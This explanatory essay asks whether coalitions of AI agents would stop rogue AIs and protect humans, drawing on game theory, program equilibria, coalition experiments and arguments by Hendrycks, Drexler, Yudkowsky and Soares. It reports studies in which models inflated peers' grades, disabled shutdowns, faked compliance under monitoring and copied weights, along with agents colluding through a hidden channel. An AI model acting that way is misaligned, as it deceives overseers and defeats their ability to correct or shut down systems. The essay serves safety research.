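Protecting weak members also requires agents to think more than one step ahead. An agent that doesn't would help expel the third member of a trio and then be left alone with a stronger partner. The model's other main assumption is that promises aren't binding, and engineers could change that one most directly.

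### Supermajorities, deposits and outside enforcers

The company could raise the share of power needed to shut an agent down above one half. If the threshold were three quarters, a coalition of 95 nearly equal agents would shrink to 85 instead of 63. But the higher threshold would also protect rogues. In a group of 100 equal agents, 25 rogues could block their own removal, because the other 75 would have exactly three quarters of the power and would need more than that.

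A higher threshold can also make a coalition less stable. Suppose three members have nearly equal power, and expelling a member takes more than 60 per cent of the coalition's power. Any two members hold about 67 per cent, so they can expel the third. Neither of them could then expel the other, because each would hold only about half of the remaining power. Under simple majority rule, the slightly stronger of the two could expel the other, and this risk keeps all three together.

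Agents could instead put down a deposit and lose it if they helped to remove an innocent member. In the three-agent division, A and B each gain 50 processors by excluding C from an equal split, so a deposit of 60 processors would make the move unprofitable. When a coalition of 95 shrinks to 63, each survivor's share grows by about half, so a deposit of slightly more than half of an agent's share would deter the removals. But A and B must not be able to seize the deposits along with C's processors, and someone must judge whether a removal was justified. If agents could lose their deposits because of a forged log after removing a real rogue, they would be slower to act against the next one.

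An outside enforcer could hold the deposits, or restore any agent that the others removed without cause. Human staff could do this if they had controls that the coalition couldn't switch off. The agents' restraint towards each other would then depend on human power, which the majority was supposed to make less necessary. Without an enforcer, agents can still agree to leave each other alone, as copies of Claude did in Anthropic's tests, but nothing binds them to the agreement. The threat of later punishment supports cooperation in repeated games, but it helps less here because an agent can't punish anyone after the others have shut it down.

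### Promises written in code

An agent might make a promise believable by letting others read the program that will carry it out. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. It is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play only once. Cooperating could mean leaving the other agent's processors alone, and defecting could mean trying to take them. The table shows the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with the first agent's payoff listed first.

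| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the ordinary game, two selfish agents both defect and get 0.

In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before choosing. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. Cooperation is stable even though the players never meet again.

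CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against an equally cooperative program that differs by a single character. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. One such program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

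Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they search far enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the statement does have a proof, which both programs find.

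By the same logic, two programs that follow a more trusting rule defect against each other. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If there were a proof that two CupodBots both defect, each would find it and defect, so again the proof exists and both defect. Two DupocBots cooperate, even though their rule is less trusting: they defect unless they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two kinds meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. An engineer who wrote a generous-sounding rule for a company's agents could easily end up with agents that defect against each other.

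Programs can simulate each other instead of relying on proofs, but simulation becomes difficult in larger groups. In one design, a program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program to decide what to do. With two players, the chain of simulations soon ends. With three, each program has to simulate two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 5 per cent, the tenth step alone involves about 600 simulations, so ninety-five agents would need a different design.

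Readable promises don't help good coalitions more than bad ones either. In principle, programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure alone, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). The five rogues could use the same method to keep each other loyal. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about this possibility, and in their experiments cooperation represents collusion between AIs that should be checking each other. They ran simulations with eight programs, in which the highest-scoring ones became more common. When every program could read the others completely, all the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation. When programs had only partial information about each other, cooperation mostly rose as the information improved.

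### Reading code and understanding a network

Language models can read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84.2 per cent of the time with all names replaced by random strings. But an agent that was wrong 12 per cent of the time would misjudge about 11 of its 94 peers on the company's network, more than the number of rogues it faced.

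Reading each other's code did not always lead models to cooperate. In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after seeing the opponent's earlier code. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to calculate which types would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their score took over. After the first round, the programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past moves. All these games had only two players.

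These experiments used short programs that a person could also check. A language model's code mostly multiplies numbers, and the model's behavior depends on billions of weights. Another agent could read every weight and still not know whether the model would seize the administrator account if it had the chance. Two copies could confirm that their weights were identical, as CliqueBot does with code. But each would learn only that the other shared its dispositions, including any flaw, and different instructions could still make them act differently. A coalition that relied on this check would also exclude every other model family.

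An agent could show its peers one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can change their programs' behaviour in any way without changing what others observe, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing an agent has the same weakness as reading the code it shows, because an agent that can tell a test from a real decision can behave well in every test and still betray its partners later.

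Agents might avoid some of these problems by handing only one decision to a short, readable program. For example, every vote to shut down a peer could go through a few lines of code that required a record of misconduct. The agents would not need to understand each other's networks to trust that code. But the company would have to make sure no agent could shut down a peer in any other way, and an agent with a stolen administrator password could bypass the program.

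### Coalitions of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of language models hold together. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. The main experiment had six agents, two running each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

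Guo and colleagues counted a set of teams as *Nash-stable* if no single agent preferred to switch. When asked only which team they preferred, agents reached a stable arrangement in 41.8 per cent of episodes. The rate rose to 58.4 per cent when they had to reason step by step, and to 73.2 per cent when the prompt told them to compare the teams' skills, likely results and coordination effort. Random assignment produced stable teams 28.3 per cent of the time.

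Much of the instability came from agents that gave inconsistent answers. When a comparison was repeated, agents gave the same answer only 64 per cent of the time with the plain prompt, compared with 86 per cent with the most detailed prompt. One agent kept joining and leaving the same team. Newer models may be more consistent. However, larger groups may be harder to keep stable. With the most detailed prompt, the stability rate fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

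Mixed groups were also stable less often than groups made up only of Claude agents (81.2 per cent of episodes) or only of GPT-4 agents (78.5 per cent), though they answered more questions correctly. A company that combines model families to avoid shared flaws might therefore get a more capable coalition that is harder to hold together.

The stability rates are based on the agents' stated preferences, which often differed from what would have earned them the most. Under the formula Guo and colleagues used to value teams, each agent was worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but would have received less than 0.20 as its share of a pair. Every agent should therefore have preferred to work alone, yet the average team had about two members. The agents may have given teamwork more weight than it has in the formula, or misjudged their own interests. Guo and colleagues also assumed that agents reported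 their preferences truthfully, which a rogue agent might not do.

Nash stability also covers only moves by a single agent. In the three-agent division, an equal split among A, B and C is Nash stable because any agent that leaves alone gets nothing, but A and B could leave together and take everything. Guo and colleagues define another standard, *core stability*, that rules out such joint moves, but their reported rates don't measure it. Their agents could not expel anyone, so the experiment could not show whether a majority would purge its own members or whether weaker members would protect each other.

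## Whether a stable majority of AIs would protect humans

Suppose the ninety-five agents defeat the five rogues and then leave each other alone, despite the pressures that make coalitions shrink. In the morning, the company's staff find the network running smoothly, but they can't tell from this whose rules the agents are following.

If the agents were enforcing the company's rules, they would return the processors to the staff and accept an order to shut down any agent, even an innocent one. They might instead be enforcing rules of their own, such as one that nobody may shut an agent down without a vote. The staff could live with such rules for years, until they wanted something the agents voted against. Or the agents might respect each other's processors but take the staff's whenever they needed more, because their agreement covers only agents.

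Any of these majorities would have stopped the five, because a group that wants to keep its processors has reason to fight thieves, whatever its other goals. So stopping rogues is weak evidence that a majority serves people. The staff would learn more by giving the agents an order they had reason to dislike.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government be designed to comply rigorously with a broad set of human laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. A majority built this way should not join in a crime, but it might not stop one either, because an agent can obey every law and still leave a rogue AI alone. AIs could also gradually take over drafting statutes, interpreting them and running the courts, and law-following agents would then be obeying rules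 largely made by other AIs.

### The AI Leviathan

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread themselves at the expense of others. He proposes the AI Leviathan as one of several remedies.

The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how human groups resist domination. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever female he chooses. Humans can band together against anyone who tries to rule them like this, and weapons help because a small person with a pistol can defeat a larger person. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate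 use of force.

In Hendrycks's version, many AIs with different aims would delegate power to a common body, or Leviathan, in exchange for protection and order. It would also represent people who consented to it, and would act against any AI that tried to seize control, whether for itself or for a malicious user. Hendrycks thinks that regulations and incentives could help prevent a malicious AI from emerging, but that a Leviathan would be the best protection against one that already existed. He wants people to build the infrastructure for open cooperation among AIs early. He cites the internet, whose designers left out security, and says decades of patches have not fully made up for the omission.

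Hendrycks also describes the plan's limits. A Leviathan works only if no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power is often very unevenly distributed. People have weapons that let the weak defeat the strong, but there may be no equivalent against an AI with few vulnerabilities. It would also be catastrophic if the cooperating AIs colluded against humans.

A body strong enough to defeat any rogue could become the decisive power. If people hold 40 per cent of all power and the Leviathan holds 60 per cent, people would need the support of members with a little over 10 per cent of all power, or about a sixth of the Leviathan's strength, to overrule it. If people hold only 10 per cent and the Leviathan holds 90 per cent, they would need members with more than 40 per cent, or about four ninths of its strength. The less power people keep, the more they depend on a split within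 the Leviathan, but the Leviathan needs unity to deal with rogues.

Hendrycks accepts that a Leviathan replaces the risk from a single agent with risks from the whole system, though he finds it plausible that a group with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful AI. As a safeguard, he hopes for an unequal partnership in which AIs would need people to function or to spread. He compares it to the one between most reef-building corals and the algae they shelter, which pass on to the corals as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they produce. But advanced AIs would get little from people in return, so engineers would have to impose the dependence artificially. He expects that AIs might eventually evolve a way around it, so it would mainly give people more time.

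Hendrycks also concludes that several of the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would unite AIs with each other but not with people. One is reciprocity, or helping those who can help in return. AIs could keep exchanging favours among themselves but stop helping people once people had nothing left to offer, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

Another is kin selection, in which animals help relatives that share their genes. In the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, such behaviour spreads when

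*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between two copies of one model, *r* would be close to 1, so almost any help worth more than it cost would qualify. Between a model and a person it would be close to zero. If AIs did evolve in this way, the forces that held a Leviathan together would also tend to leave people out of it.

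### Why collusion might be fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic about preventing collusion. He set out his case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, and revised it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He writes mainly about "oracles", systems that answer questions but don't pursue goals in the world. People would ask several oracles for plans, ask others to criticise the plans, and then choose one. The answers might be trustworthy even if none of the systems was, as long as the systems didn't conspire to deceive people. Drexler lists conditions that help or hinder such a conspiracy.

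The number of systems matters because a larger conspiracy has more members that might expose it. Suppose a plan contains a hidden trap, and each critic that sees it has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 73 per cent with three such critics, but only 12 per cent with twenty.

This helps only if one defector can ruin the conspiracy, which is Drexler's next condition. A single critic can expose a trap in a plan if the people reading its report can see that the critic is right. But sixty agents can seize processors even if forty others object.

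The systems should also differ in their histories and have opposing objectives, such as finding faults in each other's work. If all twenty critics were copies that always acted alike, the chance that none would speak up would stay at 90 per cent. This may be the hardest condition to meet, since models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes. Different jobs can still help, because a model told to find faults has less reason to overlook them than the model that wrote the plan.

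In the 2025 version, Drexler added limits on communication. Each system would exchange information only with those it needed for its task, through a few channels chosen by engineers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone turned a software service into a message board, so engineers would have to find every route that information could take.

Drexler also wants each system to make a single decision that few others can observe. This removes the threat of later punishment that holds a cartel together. If engineers use a fixed model with no memory for each question, other systems cannot later punish a critic for exposing a trap or reward it for keeping quiet.

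The last condition is that the systems should not share knowledge of their situation. A critic without information about how many others there are, or what they have been told, can't safely assume that they will keep quiet, so if it lies, it risks being the one that gets caught.

Drexler argues that engineers would choose most of these features anyway, because competing proposals give better answers, varied critics catch more errors, and fixed models give stable results. He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer each other's existence from very little information and decide to collude without communicating. He says systems that clever would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had adversarial roles, and would see that joint deception was risky or infeasible.

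Drexler's design gives little support to the argument that AIs could restrain rogues by themselves. The ninety-five agents need open channels, a shared record and repeated dealings to identify the five and act together. Drexler would remove much of this to prevent collusion. In his scheme, AIs report on each other and people decide, so the protection comes from better-informed human oversight.

### Bargains that leave people out

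Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* how a peaceful society of AIs could still exclude people. They expect AIs to collude once they are capable enough to matter, and they think a single dominant AI may well emerge instead of a society. For the sake of argument, though, they suppose that many AIs coexist and respect each other's property.

Two such AIs could agree to leave each other's belongings alone. If humans could not put up much of a fight, the agreement would not need to recognize that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that stole from people need not get a reputation as a thief, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs could be ruthless with people while still dealing scrupulously with each other, without contradiction.

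They also expect AIs to be able to make agreements in ways that people can't. AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty or redesign themselves so that others could verify their intentions. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them. People could not safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

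To show why legal ownership would not be enough, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. They predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though nobody could say exactly when or how. They admit that such predictions are never certain.

Their claim that humans would have no leverage depends on how the AIs' power is divided among them, as well as on how small the human share is. Suppose two AIs each hold 49 per cent of all power and people hold 2 per cent. Neither AI has a majority alone, but either would have one with people's support, so both have reason to bargain with people. If three AIs instead hold 33, 33 and 32 per cent, any two of them have a majority without people, and no single AI can reach one with people's support, so the same 2 per cent gives people no leverage. Even in the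 first case, people would need some way to make their ally keep its promises afterwards.

In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that if twenty AIs much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to expect a system of rewards to stop them. He said each AI could predict how the others think and cooperate with those likely to do the same, while people can't predict the AIs well enough to join that cooperation. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general claims about smart entities.

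Yudkowsky conceded that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he doubted that such systems could do enough to prevent a disaster when somebody built stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could still excel at limited tasks, such as engineering and testing defences against simulated attacks. He argued that people could then put strong defences in place before the dangerous systems arrived.

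Drexler's argument therefore depends on people controlling the design. They must decide what each system knows, remembers and can send to others, and must be able to recognise a correct warning. Limited systems must also be useful enough that reckless developers elsewhere don't overtake the people who build them. If companies mostly deploy agents with long memories and open communication, as they increasingly do, these conditions aren't met, even if his reasoning is right.

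Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that the AIs have lasting aims they could serve better by taking resources from people. It also requires that the AIs can trust each other's promises. Present-day models can't verify this by reading each other's weights, though more capable ones might find other ways. Most importantly, it requires that the AIs not care much about people. If most of the ninety-five valued the staff's welfare for its own sake, a bargain that left the staff out would be bad by their own standards.

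An AI that follows rules only because the staff can shut it down isn't rogue, but it has no reason to protect the staff once they lose that power. Premise 1 is only that rogues are few, so it could be true even if the majority behaved well solely because they were supervised.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that misaligned AIs that helped people build an aligned superintelligence would lose their last chance at power when the work succeeded. They expect such AIs to search hardest for ways to collude just before that point. If so, a long record of honest criticism on smaller questions would be a poor guide to how the AIs would behave at the final stage.

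### Whether models protect each other

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect another AI from people. They gave the models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to the other AI's shutdown. They call acting to protect the other AI "peer-preservation".

The model under test worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In some tasks, it graded a peer that the company would shut down if the grade was too low, and the evidence called for a low grade. In others, it managed a server that held the peer's weights. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a server task in which the company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission the server. The model also had a record of its past work with the peer, which showed the peer as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative.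 Fortune (2026) reported that the model had no instructions to protect the peer.

Every model protected its peer in some way. Models raised the peer's scores, changed a setting to prevent the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied the peer's weights to another server. The rates varied with the model, the task and the peer. The highest was 99 per cent, with cooperative peers. Some models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative. Models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

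Potter and colleagues did not establish why. In a second Fortune (2026) article, the researchers suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Models could also be imitating human writing, in which people often protect those they know. The reason could affect whose side a majority would take. Solidarity among AIs would favour a coalition that excluded people, while a general reluctance to harm others might protect people too.

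Other researchers have since repeated the tests on five of the models and added a test that replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tried in the added test, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection for the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty to AIs, at least in grading tasks. But a model that protects AIs and people equally might not take people's side against an AI.

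In the repeated tests, models again protected cooperative peers more, but some rates changed a lot. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning before acting raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. A single figure such as 99 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how models in general would behave.

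Training may also change the form of the behaviour more than the amount. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct was 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent after three successive stages of training. Pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent, while copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, so a developer that tested only for copied weights would have seen a large improvement.

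The experiments are also limited as evidence about rogues. The setting was fictional, and the record of past cooperation drew attention to the relationship. Most of the peers had done poor work or happened to be on the wrong server, and none had attacked anyone. AIs that spare a weak peer might not shield a dangerous one, though the agents in the July 2026 attack also helped their peers and alerted no one.

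On the company's network, the staff might ask one of the ninety-five to review an agent it had worked with for months. If the reviewer inflated that agent's score, the staff would have no warning. A published rule that models must report other AIs' misconduct would make the developer's expectations clear. But models in these experiments overrode explicit instructions, so a developer would need to test whether its models follow the rule when doing so would get a familiar peer shut down. Some Claude models openly refused tasks because they considered the shutdown unethical. That is safer than a false score because the staff learn that they need another reviewer.

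### Giving AIs a stake in peace

If AIs can't be relied on to care about people, people could try to make peace more beneficial to AIs than conflict. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the draft on the polarity problem, propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between people and a misaligned AI. People want to switch the AI off because it uses resources for aims they don't share. The AI expects this and has reason to disable people first, which gives people even more reason to act quickly.

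Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be switched off and has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't reliably help either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it, and the right makes the AI better off only by making people worse off.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small exchanges. People might trade computing power for a cure for a disease, and each side would value what it got more than what it gave. A long series of such exchanges could be worth far more than a war. Salib and Goldstein compare this to countries that avoid fighting because they trade.

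In the earlier example of an attempt to seize control, an AI had reason to try once its chance of success exceeded 1 per cent. If trade made peace ten times as valuable, that threshold would rise to 10 per cent, which would deter many uncertain attempts. But an AI that was 90 per cent sure of success would still attack unless it valued peace nearly as much as control.

Trade could also lead selfish AIs to protect humans. If the ninety-five earned most of their computing power by selling services to the staff, a rogue that attacked the staff would threaten that supply, so the ninety-five would have reason to stop it.

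The main objection is that people may run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to offer for much longer than many expect, partly because people may remain better than AIs at some valuable activities. Even if they don't, both sides can still gain from trade because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or five repairs. The AI gives up one design for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If the AI trades half a design for each repair, it gives up half as much as it would by making the repair itself, and the person gets 2.5 designs an hour instead of one.

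But the AI might gain even more by taking the land and energy that keep the person alive and using them to run a second AI, which could perhaps make another 100 designs an hour. Comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than ignoring each other, so taking could still be better than trading. People's property would then be safe only while someone enforced their rights to it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to enforce property rights for each other but not for people.

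Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs survive and spread. He wants to preserve human control while it lasts, whereas Salib and Goldstein would use rights to give AIs a reason for peace when control is no longer assured. Granting rights early could give AIs the wealth to escape control sooner, but AIs might not trust an offer that people made only after losing their advantage.

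### Norms that AI societies form themselves

Emergent machine ethics is a research programme about norms that arise among AIs without a designer, whereas most alignment work tries to give a system values from outside. Researchers in the programme ask what rules a society of interacting AIs would develop and whether those rules would include people. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026), a paper for a workshop on the subject, applies Aristotle's classification of governments by how many rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves.

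Inoue considers three possible futures. A single dominant AI could be a good monarch or a tyrant, depending on whether alignment succeeded. A few competing powers would probably rule in their own interests, because any that held back would lose ground to the others. The most promising future in her analysis is an "ecosystem", an idea from Japanese researchers in which many AIs, people and companies depend on one another. She expects powerful AIs to help keep such a network stable because its collapse would threaten their own goals.

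She also describes how the ecosystem could fail. Agents might choose quick gains over long-term stability or use up shared resources, and one agent's malfunction could spread through the network. She doesn't settle what separates a stable order from such a breakdown. The paper classifies thought experiments and doesn't test any agents, so it doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is.

The main objection is that a network can be stable without including people. AIs that depend on each other for computing power and information have reason to keep each other running, but not to keep people fed. Inoue's conclusion follows only if AIs also depend on people, a dependence that Hendrycks thinks evolution would erode. Norms emerge easily, but they need not protect people, because punishment can stabilise almost any norm, including one against reporting to humans.

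Researchers could test part of this on existing models by having mixed groups of agents and people share a resource for many rounds, then gradually reducing what the people contribute. If the agents kept honouring the people's shares after the people had nothing left to trade, the norm would not depend on people's usefulness. If the shares shrank along with the contributions, the agents would have been treating people as trading partners, and the protection would probably disappear when people stopped being useful.
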